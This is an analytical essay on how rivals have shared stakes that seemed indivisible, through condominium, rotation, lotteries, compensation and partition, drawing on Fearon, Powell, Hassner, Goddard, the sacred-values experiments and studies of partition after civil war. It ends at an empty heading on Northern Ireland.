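# Sharing what seemed indivisible: joint sovereignty, rotation and other historical settlements

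## What makes a stake indivisible, and the ways it has been shared

Pheasant Island is an uninhabited islet in the Bidasoa, the river that separates Irún in Spain from Hendaye in France. The two states have ruled it jointly since 1856 and have alternated every six months since 1902. Caballero (2026), in *España traspasa a Francia la jurisdicción de la isla de los Faisanes*, reported that civil and military officials of both countries attended a ceremony on 29 July 2026 at which the Spanish flag was lowered and the French one raised. France's turn began on 1 August and runs to the end of January.

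Claimants to a throne, a holy place or a province have often insisted that it must go whole to one of them. A stake is indivisible in this sense if the rivals say that splitting it would destroy its value or make it impossible for anyone to hold. Yet rivals have shared many such stakes by ruling together, taking turns, handing the stake to an outsider or leaving its ownership undecided. Historians and lawyers have studied these settlements case by case, and theorists of war have studied the bargaining behind them.

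### Three senses of the word

Some stakes cannot be physically divided. The South Pole is a single point, and by custom most monarchies allow only one person on the throne at a time. Such cases are rarer than talk of indivisibility suggests. Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, begins by remarking that almost everything can be divided one way or another, and that people who call a thing indivisible usually mean that it loses much of its value when divided. A wall topped with barbed wire could split Jerusalem in two, but much of what makes people want the city would be gone. Young relates that when India and Pakistan separated in 1947, officials ripped a dictionary in two and gave Pakistan A to K and India the rest.

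In the remaining sense, a stake is indivisible because of what the claimants believe. Dumper, in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, borrows the political scientist Ron Hassner's word for holy places, "non-fungible": believers will not exchange, divide or take compensation for them as they might for farmland or mineral deposits. The political scientist Stacie Goddard argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that such convictions arise from the way rivals justify their claims to territory while they negotiate. In the passage from her later book reproduced in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she applies "indivisible" to territory that rivals cannot divide by negotiation, shared sovereignty, compensation or any other mechanism. A place can therefore be easy to divide or share and still count as indivisible because nobody will agree to do so.

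Jerusalem is plainly indivisible in the second sense and, for many of its claimants, in the third. The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of indivisibility may not work for another. For example, taking turns lets claimants share a throne that only one person can hold at a time, but it does not help if their subjects believe that someone who steps down every other year is not a real king.

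### The range of bargains that beat fighting

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when a bargain would spare both of them the costs of war. Suppose two sides dispute a stake worth 1. Side A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. The total is only 0.8 because the war costs the two sides 0.2 between them. Any split that gives A more than 0.5 and B more than 0.3 leaves both better off than fighting, so A's share can be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In general it runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's probability of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of war, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

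The model measures those costs relative to the value of the stake, which makes it hard to learn from small examples. Pheasant Island covers 6,820 square metres, according to Bockman's *The island that switches countries every six months*. Even a brief war would cost France and Spain many times what the island is worth to them, so almost any arrangement falls within the range that both would prefer to war. The easy handover there is therefore weak evidence about whether Jerusalem could be shared.

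Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Each side must like half the stake for certain at least as well as an even chance of all or nothing. It must be possible to divide the stake at any point.

Without that last assumption, one side must get everything and the other nothing. The side left with nothing would rather fight, because war offers A 0.5 and B 0.3, although both would have accepted a 60–40 split if one had been possible. The exception is a war so damaging that fighting is no better than giving in. If fighting inflicted losses of 0.4 or more on B, for example, B would let A have the whole stake. Indivisibility is therefore dangerous when the losses from war are small relative to the value of the stake.

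A stake that can be divided but loses value when it is creates the same problem. Suppose that Jerusalem, or anything like it, loses four-fifths of its value to both sides once a border runs through it. Any division then leaves only 0.2 to share. A 60–40 split gives A 0.12 and B 0.08, and both would rather risk a war.

Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of his three explanations for war between rational states. The other two are private information, which each side has reason to misrepresent, and the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. He doubts indivisibility on practical grounds, since states usually bargain over many things at once, can pay each other, and can in principle alternate or draw lots. If they do none of this, he suspects that domestic politics, rather than the nature of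 the stake, stops them.

### Putting a middle outcome back

Taking turns suits a stake that must stay whole. Under *rotation*, an office or site passes between claimants in a fixed order, with turns that recur. Each side holds all of it for part of the time, and time can be divided as finely as the sides like. If A has the stake for 60 per cent of the time, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. Equal turns give A 0.5, exactly what war is worth to it, so A has no reason to prefer them to war. Going first can give A a reason, because a turn now is worth more than a turn later. If both sides value each turn at nine-tenths of the one before, the side that starts gets about 0.53 and the other 0.47. All of this depends on the *handover*, when the present holder must give up the office or site to the next. An *alternation pact* is an agreement between rival parties or leaders to hold an executive office one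 after the other. Some pacts provide for only one exchange, so the first holder has no later turn to lose by refusing to hand over.

Under joint rule, both sides hold the stake at the same time and divide its powers and proceeds, such as council seats, posts and revenue. Between states, this is called a *condominium*, a territory over which two or more states hold sovereignty jointly without dividing it into national zones. Within one state, the nearest equivalent is *power-sharing*, in which rules give each community a fixed part in government, often with vetoes. In the example, a 60–40 division of the proceeds would satisfy both sides if the joint administration works. War would leave the two sides with 0.8 of the stake's value between them, so if deadlock and duplicated offices waste more than a fifth of the full value, no division of the remainder can make both sides better off than fighting.

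A lottery divides the chance of getting the stake. Both sides would accept any draw that gives A between a 50 and a 70 per cent chance, and a 60 per cent chance reproduces the odds of the war without the fighting. Young gives a small example from the 1947 partition of India. The viceroy had twelve state carriages, six trimmed in gold and six in silver, and his aide-de-camp, Peter Howes, did not want to break up the sets. He tossed a coin, and India won the gold ones. But rivals seldom use lotteries when much is at stake. Young attributes this to risk aversion, and cites a survey about where to put a toxic-waste facility in Austria, in which 62 per cent of respondents thought a lottery inappropriate. Even if both sides agree to a draw, the loser gets nothing, while war is still worth 0.5 to A or 0.3 to B, so the loser may still prefer to fight. This is why Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment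 Problem*, treats indivisibility as a problem of promises.

Compensation lets one side keep the whole stake. If A takes it and gives B something worth between 0.3 and 0.5, A is left with between 0.5 and 0.7, and both are back in the range. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Fearon notes that in 1898 President McKinley also looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the war still happened. Compensation need not be money. Egypt recovered the Sinai from Israel in return for concessions that included diplomatic recognition. In the Austrian survey, 93 per cent of respondents accepted some form of compensation for the community that took the waste, and most preferred it in kind, such as a new hospital. People who would resent a cheque may accept a hospital, though nobody wants a waste site, whereas both sides want a shrine.

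Rivals may also give the stake to an outside holder. After the toss for the carriages, the coachman's ceremonial posthorn was left over, and Howes settled the matter by taking it himself. An *internationalized city* is a larger example, a contested city put under an international body or several powers instead of one claimant. But if neither claimant gets anything, both have 0 and would rather fight. An outside holder restores a middle outcome only if the claimants keep enough of what they wanted (trade through the port, say, or worship at the shrine), or if each places a high value on keeping the place out of the other's hands. A *guarantor*, by contrast, is an outside power that undertakes to uphold a settlement between others, and it need not hold the stake.

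The remaining device separates ownership from use. Young's advice for most indivisible things is to divide rights over the object and leave the object alone. His sketch for Jerusalem has a council of the city's religious and ethnic groups, neighbourhood authorities that run local services, and free access to the holy places. Some settlements share out use while leaving the title unresolved:

- A *claim freeze* is a treaty rule under which states neither recognize nor give up existing claims, and may not make new ones.
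- *Non-appropriation* is the rule that no state may claim sovereignty over outer space or a celestial body.
- The *Status Quo* is the set of Ottoman-era rules that freeze each community's rights in certain holy places in Jerusalem and Bethlehem.

In the example, a division of use works whenever A values its rights at 0.5 or more and B values its rights at 0.3 or more. The two sides may value the same rights differently, so the total can exceed 1. If A cares mostly about access at festivals and B about the upkeep of the building, both may do better than under any division of the site.

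Real settlements combine these devices. In Vienna after the Second World War, Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union each ran one sector, while a four-power council ran the centre under a rotating chairmanship. Young's list of eight methods also includes giving the stake to whoever has the best claim. This last method does not restore a middle outcome, and it works only where the losers accept the ranking of claims, as younger sons once accepted primogeniture.

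### What a condominium is not

Lawyers long doubted that joint sovereignty was possible. Bartelson (2011), in *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty*, quotes Hans Morgenthau's claim that sovereignty over one territory "cannot reside simultaneously in two different authorities". The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht saw nothing in legal theory to rule out a permanent division of sovereignty by agreement. His practical objection was that states friendly enough to run a condominium would find something simpler.

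Samuels (2008), in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, replies that critics have blamed the condominium for the failures of other arrangements. The arrangements differ in who holds sovereignty over the territory. A condominium belongs jointly to the states that govern it. A *protectorate* has ceded certain powers by agreement, typically over defence and foreign affairs, to a stronger state, but the two do not own it together. Under a *mandate*, which the League of Nations devised after the First World War, a state administered a territory under the League's supervision and had no sovereignty over it. The same was true of the United Nations trusteeships that followed, even when several states shared the administration. Britain, Australia and New Zealand ran Nauru together without becoming its joint sovereigns. A *co-principality* is a state with two princes as joint heads,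 as the president of France and the bishop of Urgell are in Andorra, and it belongs to neither of them.

Samuels thinks that caretakers make short-sighted decisions that owners would avoid, so the record of mandates is weak evidence about condominiums. The argument has some merit, but it also conveniently excludes failures, and he concedes that Britain and Egypt behaved like caretakers in Sudan, which was legally a condominium. His better evidence is the Gulf of Fonseca, which has fish and minerals. In 1992 the International Court of Justice held that El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua jointly own its waters, apart from a three-mile coastal strip for each.

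### Four views of what makes sharing last

The arithmetic shows that a middle outcome exists, but the claimants may still refuse it. Fearon's example is the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but he supposes that no one thought of this because it would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* takes a more optimistic view of such convictions, drawing on cognitive and evolutionary studies of religion to argue that even conflicts over sacred land can be settled.

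Writers on these settlements disagree about what makes one last. Some hold that sharing works for any stake, as long as promises are binding. Others think the obstacle is the belief that the stake cannot be shared, and that such beliefs can change. Advocates of *partition*, the division of a territory into separate states or separately governed zones, would move the rivals apart. Some would leave ownership undecided, permanently if necessary, and settle only who may do what.

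## Two views of the obstacle: promises that do not bind and beliefs that forbid a split

Two states that cannot divide a province could draw lots for it. In the example of A and B, a draw with the same odds as the war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, against 0.5 and 0.3 for fighting. Powell's general argument is that war over something indivisible gives each side some chance of getting it but also inflicts losses, so both would do better with a draw at the same odds. This is true even of a side that likes risk and would turn down a certain half, because the draw is a gamble too. A bargaining range therefore still exists when the stake is indivisible.

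The problem is that the loser of the draw may still prefer to fight. Powell compares this to a contract dispute. Both parties can save legal costs by going to an arbitrator who gives each about the same chance as a court would, but arbitration is pointless if the loser can ignore the ruling or sue anyway. States have no court above them to enforce a ruling. Powell concludes that indivisibility is one form of the commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three explanations for war to two.

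### How costly a breach has to be

The same numbers show how much enforcement each way of sharing needs. A lottery will hold only if the loser would face a penalty for breaking it, on top of the ordinary damage from war, of at least 0.5 if the loser is A and 0.3 if it is B. An outside power's threats or lost trade might be enough, but the requirement is demanding.

Rotation needs much less. In the earlier example of equal turns, A will agree to go first because that is worth 0.53 to it. When its first turn ends, A is in the position of the side that goes second, and the rest of the arrangement is worth only 0.47 to it. War is still worth 0.5, so A would rather fight than hand over the stake. But it would gain only about 0.03 by fighting, and a modest penalty would remove that gain. B has no reason to break the rotation. A would gain more by fighting if holding the stake improved its chances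 in a war, as holding a fortress would.

Power can also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the stake. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will soon jump from 0.6 to 0.85. War will then be worth 0.75 to A, which will accept nothing less. That leaves B at most 0.25, while fighting now is worth 0.3 to it. A can promise to accept a smaller share later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. If B cares mostly about the long run, it attacks while it can. In this example, B attacks if A's chance rises by more than 0.2, which is the total the two sides lose by fighting. The rise must also be sudden, because if it came in small steps, B would always lose less by waiting one more step than by going to war, and A could always offer enough to keep the peace.

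If Powell is right, a settlement should last as long as each side would lose more than it gained by breaking it, whatever anyone believes about the stake. It should be most likely to break down when one side is quickly getting stronger.

### Where the refusal to divide comes from

Other scholars think the refusal itself needs explaining. In *To Halve and to Hold* (2003), Ron Hassner gives three conditions that make a place resist division. It must be cohesive, so that losing a part spoils the whole. Its boundaries must be clear, so that everyone knows what a concession would give away. And it must have no substitute. Holy places usually meet all three. Hassner calls a dispute over such a place a conflict "that cannot be resolved by negotiation or compromise", a line quoted in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*.

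According to Powell's summary of Hassner's later work, the longer a dispute over territory lasts, the more people come to see the territory as indivisible. If so, settlements that leave ownership undecided in the hope that passions will cool would be less likely to work.

In Ireland, a stake seems to have become indivisible within living memory. According to *Ulster Will Fight* (Goddard 2009), all sides in the nineteenth century regarded shared sovereignty as a legitimate way to settle the Anglo-Irish conflict. On 11 April 1912, Liberals and moderate Irish nationalists introduced a Home Rule bill, which would have given Ireland its own parliament under the Crown, and they expected it to pass easily. But British Conservatives refused to accept self-government for Ireland unless it excluded the north, and nationalists saw partition as an affront to the integrity of the nation. Irish politicians,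 who had long said that the Irish could be both a separate nation and subjects of the empire, now rejected any allegiance to the Crown, and compromise proved impossible between 1912 and 1921.

Religion and nationality had divided people in Ireland long before 1912, so Goddard looks for the cause in what politicians said. Politicians choose justifications that will win them support, and some of these leave no room to admit that the other side has a case. A leader who has rallied followers with such a justification can no longer recognize the opponent's demand as legitimate, even if doing so would now be useful. This explains the timing of the change better than ancient hatred does. Still, "all sides" is too broad, since Parliament had already rejected Home Rule bills in 1886 and 1893, and the change after 1912 may have been smaller than Goddard suggests.

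A government may refuse to give up land it does not want because it fears setting a precedent. Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, imagines a country with one poor region that drains the budget and another that has oil and gold. Letting the poor region go would save money, but the rich one might then demand the same. This fear should vanish in a state with only two peoples, because once one has left, no other group remains to follow it. Toft points to Czechoslovakia, which split peacefully. The minority values the land as its homeland and as part of its identity as a group. Toft expects war when a minority demands independence and the government fears the precedent.

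Toft compares Moscow's dealings with Tatarstan and Chechnya between 1991 and 1994. War broke out with Chechnya, which demanded independence, but not with Tatarstan, which asked only for more autonomy. The comparison is decent evidence that the minority's demand matters, but it cannot show that fear of precedent matters, because Moscow worried about setting a precedent in both cases.

The governments Toft describes are closer to Powell's states than to Hassner's believers. They refuse because conceding now would weaken their bargaining position later, and they could safely concede if something set the case apart from others. Critics of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, thought he should have freed the Baltic republics on the ground that the Soviet Union had annexed them by force. No other union republic could have claimed the same.

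The minorities Toft describes are harder to fit into a bargaining model. Theorists who doubt indivisibility usually reply that the other side can offer compensation. Toft answers that Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens all refused such offers, and that their refusals need explaining. They may have thought the offers too small, doubted they would be honored, or objected to accepting compensation at all.

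### What the lottery leaves out

Goddard (2009), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, complains that rational-choice theories "assume away the problem of indivisibility". Powell, responding to Hassner, Goddard and Toft by name, accepts that people may well bargain harder over some things than others. But he argues that drawing lots is still better than fighting a war, so indivisibility cannot be the cause of the war.

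His answer works only if the claimants care about nothing except who gets the stake and the losses from fighting. The draw leaves each side just 0.1 better off than war. Suppose B regards gambling for a shrine as a betrayal of it, and the shame would outweigh this gain. Fighting for the shrine and losing would bring no such shame. B would then rather fight than draw lots, even if someone could reliably make the loser accept the result.

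Whether real claimants are like this is an empirical question.

### Offers of money and offers of recognition

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, put hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in these deals. Some were what the researchers call moral absolutists, who would refuse a compromise however much their people gained in return. Among settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about giving up any part of the Land of Israel. Among students, 54 per cent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and more than 80 per cent of refugees were absolutists about the right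 of return.

Each participant read one of three versions of a deal, assigned at random. One was the bare compromise, another added a material benefit, and the third added a concession by the other side over something that it held sacred. The researchers ran two experiments with each group. These are the terms of one from each:

| Group | Bare compromise | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
|---|---|---|---|
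| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up the right to the West Bank that it holds sacred |
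| Students | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally renounces the right to the West Bank that it holds sacred |

The symbolic additions were meant to have no practical effect. For instance, the settlers' deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so the Palestinians' only addition was to renounce the claim to return.

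Absolutists reacted with more anger and more support for violent opposition when the deal came with a material benefit. The other participants opposed the deal less when it included the benefit. The pattern was the same in the second experiment with settlers, where the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, rather than money.

Disbelief in a payment due to run for a hundred years does not explain why absolutists became angrier while others, reading the same words, softened. If people had thought the offer worthless, it should have left their reactions unchanged.

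The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut absolutist students' odds of reacting with intense anger and disgust by about half. Among absolutist refugees, the odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack also fell by about half. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three-quarters, although the drop in their average support narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06, one-tailed).

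The researchers also asked how likely the deal was to be carried out successfully and peacefully. The symbolic concessions made people less hostile to the deal but did not seem to make them more confident in it. Powell's theory is only about broken promises, so it is hard to see how it could explain the drop in hostility unless the concessions made the other side's promises more believable.

Participants disliked all of these deals, and the experiments measured how strongly, so they do not show that anyone would accept one. The questions about violence also asked settlers and refugees what support they expected from their own group, which is different from being ready to fight. Even so, politicians on both sides said similar things outside the survey. Ginges and colleagues quote Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad, who said in June 2006 that Israel should apologize for 1948 and that the two sides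 could then talk about negotiating over the right of return.

### Later tests

Most of the follow-up work comes from the same circle of researchers. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Scott Atran, one of the original team, as saying that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. He adds that the effect does not depend on religion, since it appears with Iran's right to nuclear capability and the Palestinian right of return, neither of which began as a religious cause. *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (2013) found that Palestinians who treat the central issues as sacred are also less open to social influence, so their neighbours may struggle to change their minds. A later review, *What Sustains Wars*, repeats the warning that paying off committed opponents could well backfire.

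The list of countries is impressive, but an independent replication of the 2007 design with new samples would add more than another country would. The nearest outside evidence is a study of gestures, *Appeals to shared suffering in the context of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* (Reinhardt and Whitehouse, 2025), in which 159 Muslim and Jewish Americans were shown a politician's speech from December 2023 about the suffering of both peoples. The speech increased their trust in the other side and their openness to friendship with its members, and some of the effect remained three days later. This is consistent with the finding about symbolic concessions, but the participants lived in America and nobody asked them to give anything up.

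### The idea of the land and the ground itself

Even people who hold a land sacred may have room to negotiate. The anthropologist Richard Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that believers have two conceptions of that land. One is an ideal, such as the Jerusalem of the prayer "Next year in Jerusalem", which has to stay whole. The other is the physical place, such as the city where Jews and Arabs already lead largely separate lives. Negotiators could divide the physical place if they left the ideal intact.

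Sosis thinks this is possible because the edges of sacred land are vague, so the land does not meet Hassner's condition of clear boundaries. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, people in the Israeli town of Tzfat told Sosis that the holy men buried there and in neighbouring Meron protected both towns from attack. On 4 August 2002, a suicide bomber killed nine people on a bus at the Meron junction. When Sosis went back to his interviewees, they explained that the junction lay outside Meron's historical borders.

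It is a good example of a flexible boundary, but they lost nothing by moving it. The 46 per cent of settlers who ruled out giving up land were thinking of real hills and towns. Governments have been more flexible than those settlers. Israeli governments had proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel since 1972, yet Israel agreed in 1993 to hand Gaza's administration to the Palestine Liberation Organization, and removed its settlers from there in 2005.

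Sosis limits his claim to land. He grants that shrines, cemeteries and houses of worship, like sacred objects, are generally indivisible. These places have definite walls and gates, people make them sacred by ritual, and the wrong conduct can defile them. His argument may therefore apply to a province or even a city, but it does not challenge Hassner's account of a single church or mosque.

### Enforcement first or meaning first

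The two views differ on what negotiators should do first. If commitment is the whole problem, negotiators should make sure that whoever breaks the agreement loses by it, without waiting for anyone to feel differently about the stake. The sacred-value researchers would begin by recognizing what each side holds sacred. Negotiators often leave sacred issues until last or try to get past them with money. Atran and Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, argue in *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008) that this makes a settlement harder, because people take the offer of money as an insult.

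The statistical evidence is mixed. *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims* (Hensel and Mitchell, 2005) examines 191 territorial disputes in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. Where states valued the land for intangible reasons, such as identity or a sacred site, armed clashes and wars were more likely, as Hassner would expect. But peaceful agreements were much more likely too, which surprised Hensel and Mitchell. If intangible value ruled out bargains, there should have been fewer agreements. Perhaps governments give such land more attention of every kind. The finding would also fit Powell's view that the hard part is keeping an agreement, but a count of agreements does not show how long they lasted. The sample leaves out Jerusalem and Kashmir.

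The two obstacles also affect each other. A penalty deters only people who weigh it against what they might gain, and a leader whose followers regard the settlement as treason may win support by breaking it. Information about costs also influences some people more than others. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* (2021) found that a warning about the future of Israeli democracy could change non-religious Jewish Israelis' attitudes to the conflict, but it found only partial support for the broader idea that telling people about losses helps to resolve such conflicts.

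Changing the meaning of a stake is not an easy alternative, because politicians and preachers cannot necessarily undo a belief they have created. In a passage that Sosis quotes, Toft points out that a stake people have made indivisible may be as hard to divide as one that is indivisible by nature. Ireland's politicians hardened their positions within a generation, but their successors may not have been able to soften them as fast.

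A long-lived settlement can help separate the two explanations if there is evidence of what the claimants thought of it. If rivals keep to the rules for generations while still denying each other's rights, enforcement has been enough. But if they stop keeping to the rules when the penalty for breaking them is no lighter and the gain no greater, something other than enforcement was sustaining the settlement. Where nobody ever tested the penalty, it is hard to tell whether the claimants were afraid to break the settlement or no longer wanted to.

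## The case for separation: partition against power-sharing after civil war

After a civil war, each side knows the other was willing to kill for what they fought over. In the 1990s, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann concluded that some peoples who have fought such a war should stop trying to share a state.

Kaufmann's argument begins with mixed districts, where each community keeps weapons in case the other attacks and sees the other's weapons as preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*. A village surrounded by the other group is hard to defend, so its kin elsewhere have reason to strike early, while they can still rescue it. War then hardens the division. Stories of atrocities circulate, and Kaufmann thinks nobody can stay neutral because people can easily tell who belongs to which group. Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*,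 quotes Kaufmann's conclusion that the war cannot end until the populations live in "defensible, mostly homogeneous regions".

In *When All Else Fails*, Kaufmann (1998) supports separation only in the most extreme cases, where massive violence is otherwise almost certain. He regards it as the lesser of two evils.

The case for separation rests on a commitment problem. A minority that hands in its weapons has to rely on the majority's police, and the majority cannot bind itself to protect people who can no longer resist. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object in *What's in a Line?* that the same problem could follow any civil war. In most civil wars, killers find their victims through local knowledge of who supports whom, and seldom by appearance. The objection is fair, but it undermines only Kaufmann's claim that ethnic wars are special. If separation solves the commitment problem, it might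 solve it after other wars too.

### The price of staying armed

In Kaufmann's account, rival groups fight out of fear. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev gives another reason for fighting, which would remain even if each side understood the other perfectly. To keep sharing, the two sides must deter each other, and deterrence is expensive.

Suppose that two equally strong sides each hold half of a stake worth 1, and that each must maintain forces costing 0.15 over the life of the arrangement. Sharing is then worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to each. A war at even odds that destroys 0.1 of value for each side and ends the rivalry for good is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so both would rather fight. An unequal split would not help, because the two sides together get 0.7 from armed sharing and 0.8 from war. Fearon's model has a bargaining range because it assumes that peace costs nothing, but here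 spending on arms eliminates that range.

War's advantage over sharing depends heavily on the assumption that war ends the rivalry. If the winner had to keep using 0.15 to hold down the loser, war would be worth half of 0.85, minus 0.1, which is 0.325, and sharing would again be the better choice.

Partition could reduce the cost of defence. If a good border cut each side's arms bill to 0.05, partition would be better than war as long as drawing the border destroyed less than a tenth of the stake's value. A province might pass this test, but a city that loses four-fifths of its value when divided would fail badly. A new border does not always reduce arms spending, though. India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly since 1947, and Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a bloody war from 1998 to 2000, after Eritrea's secession.

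### Vetoes instead of borders

Power-sharing does not require trust either, at least in theory. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), the political scientist Arend Lijphart recommended four devices: a governing coalition of all the main communities, a veto for each over vital matters, government posts and public money shared in proportion to population, and self-government for each community in its own affairs. A minority has less to fear from a hostile majority that needs its consent for important decisions. But Lijphart drew his model largely from the Netherlands and other small European democracies, where communities were not deciding whether to disarm.

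Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie's *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003) covers 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. It records whether each settlement shared out political, territorial, military and economic power, and finds that peace was more likely to last when more of these were shared. One plausible reason is that the different forms of power-sharing back each other up, so a party that loses an election still has officers in the army.

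Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, consider regional autonomy the most dangerous compromise. It gives separatist leaders a government, schools and a budget they can use to build a nation, while the central government keeps its claim to the region. The two governments then quarrel over who decides what. Full independence leaves them few decisions to make jointly, and anyone who wants to escalate a dispute has to cross an international border.

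Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reply that this does not explain why a nationalist government would drop its claim to a region merely because the region had become a state. They add that identities change too slowly to explain what happens in the first years after a war.

Advocates of separation disagree about what has to be separated. Chapman and Roeder argue that it is the governments, and they do not count anything short of independence. Kaufmann, in his early work, cared mainly about where people live. Johnson (2008), in *Partitioning to Peace*, built an index of how completely each partition separated the warring groups.

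### Five counts of the record

| Study | Wars covered | Partitions or settlements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sambanis | 125 civil wars since 1944 | 21 partitions, with or without recognition | War within two years in 5 of 21 partitions and 27 of 104 other cases |
| Hartzell and Hoddie | 38 negotiated endings, 1945–98 | Settlements scored on four kinds of power-sharing | Peace more durable with more kinds |
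| Chapman and Roeder | 72 "civil wars of nationalism", 1945–2002 | 7 partitions, all producing recognized states | Peace more likely to survive two years than under a single government |
| Johnson | Civil wars ending in partition, 1945–2004 | Partitions graded by separation of peoples | No renewed violence for at least five years where separation was complete |
| Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl | 145 civil wars, 1945–99 | 12 partitions on a strict list, 22 on a lenient one | No significant effect on the return of war |

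In Sambanis's data, the failure rate is almost the same with partition (24 per cent) as without it (26 per cent). Eight of the 27 failures without partition were wars still going on when he wrote, such as those in Turkey and Sri Lanka. Excluding them lowers the rate without partition to 20 per cent. Sambanis reports that dropping these wars did not affect his results.

Chapman and Roeder's finding rests on seven partitions, of which they count only Palestine as a failure. With so few cases, a decision about one country can change the result. Croatia, the clearest example, won independence after fighting the Yugoslav army in 1991, then fought until 1995 against the Serbs of its Krajina region, who wanted to secede from it. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl date the partition to 1991, before the second war, while Chapman and Roeder date it to 1995, when peace followed. Using 1991 cuts Chapman and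 Roeder's estimate of partition's effect by 44 per cent and leaves it barely significant. The earlier date is more convincing, since Croatia joined the United Nations in May 1992 and the Krajina Serbs never got their state.

The result also weakens if the test counts only a return to full civil war, not lesser violence, and again if it excludes wars that were not about nationhood, such as Burma's communist rebellion. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl classify 39 of the 72 wars as nationalist, and among those the effect is no longer significant (*p* = 0.12). But with only a few partitions among those 39 wars, a real benefit could easily fail to reach significance. Their criticism shows that Chapman and Roeder's evidence is fragile, but it does not show that partition fails.

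### Why the studies part ways

The results depend largely on how partition is defined. Sambanis's 21 partitions include Vietnam, whose war ended in 1975 with the country reunited. Chapman and Roeder count Bosnia as a partition because it left Yugoslavia, but the three peoples who fought the war there share one state with a rotating presidency. Someone studying whether those peoples could live under one government would classify Bosnia as power-sharing.

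The length of the follow-up period also matters. Chapman and Roeder chose two years to keep out unrelated shocks, but a border is meant to last much longer. Under a two-year test, Eritrea's separation counts as a success, because its next war with Ethiopia began seven years after the previous one ended. Sambanis also looked at the cases he could follow for ten years. War had returned in 5 of 11 partitions and 24 of 70 other cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

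Most of these studies do not directly compare partition with power-sharing. Chapman and Roeder's baseline is a single government over both sides, which may be a coalition with vetoes or an army that has defeated its opponents. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl excluded government victories as a check and still found no benefit from partition. Hartzell and Hoddie, by contrast, looked only at wars that ended in a negotiated settlement. They also coded what the agreements promised, whereas Chapman and Roeder coded what governments put into practice.

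Comparing settlements is also difficult because they are not assigned at random. In Chapman and Roeder's data, the wars that ended in partition had typically killed about a million people, roughly ten times as many as those that ended under a single government. Deadlier wars were more likely to resume, which may make partition look worse than it is. But armed peacekeepers were present in 71 per cent of the partitions and only 33 per cent of the single-government cases, which may make partition look better. The same problem affects power-sharing, since leaders who can agree on a cabinet, an army and a budget may already be the ones least likely to go back to war.

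Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl paired partitioned wars with similar wars that ended in other ways. On their strict list of partitions, peace held less often after partition, by 33 percentage points (*p* = 0.07). The pairs were not close matches, because few unpartitioned wars resemble the partitioned ones. Pairing also adjusts only for differences that researchers have measured, and the data do not include the resolve of leaders or the patience of a foreign patron.

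Fearon argues in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004) that if great powers support partition once violence is bad enough, separatists elsewhere will learn to produce that violence. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl suggest Kosovo as a possible case, since its rebels had watched other countries recognize Bosnia and Croatia. Kaufmann answers that few groups would start a civil war because of a foreign example, since war is so damaging and uncertain. If Fearon is right, a partition could bring peace where it happened and still do harm overall.

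Johnson has since moved away from part of Kaufmann's reasoning. In *Partition and Peace in Civil Wars*, he attributes these wars less to hatred between groups than to the breakdown of the state. He concludes that displaced minorities can return peacefully after a partition once a minimal state is in place. If so, separation may be needed only until a state can protect people, and that state need not be ethnically uniform.

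### Northern Ireland since 1998

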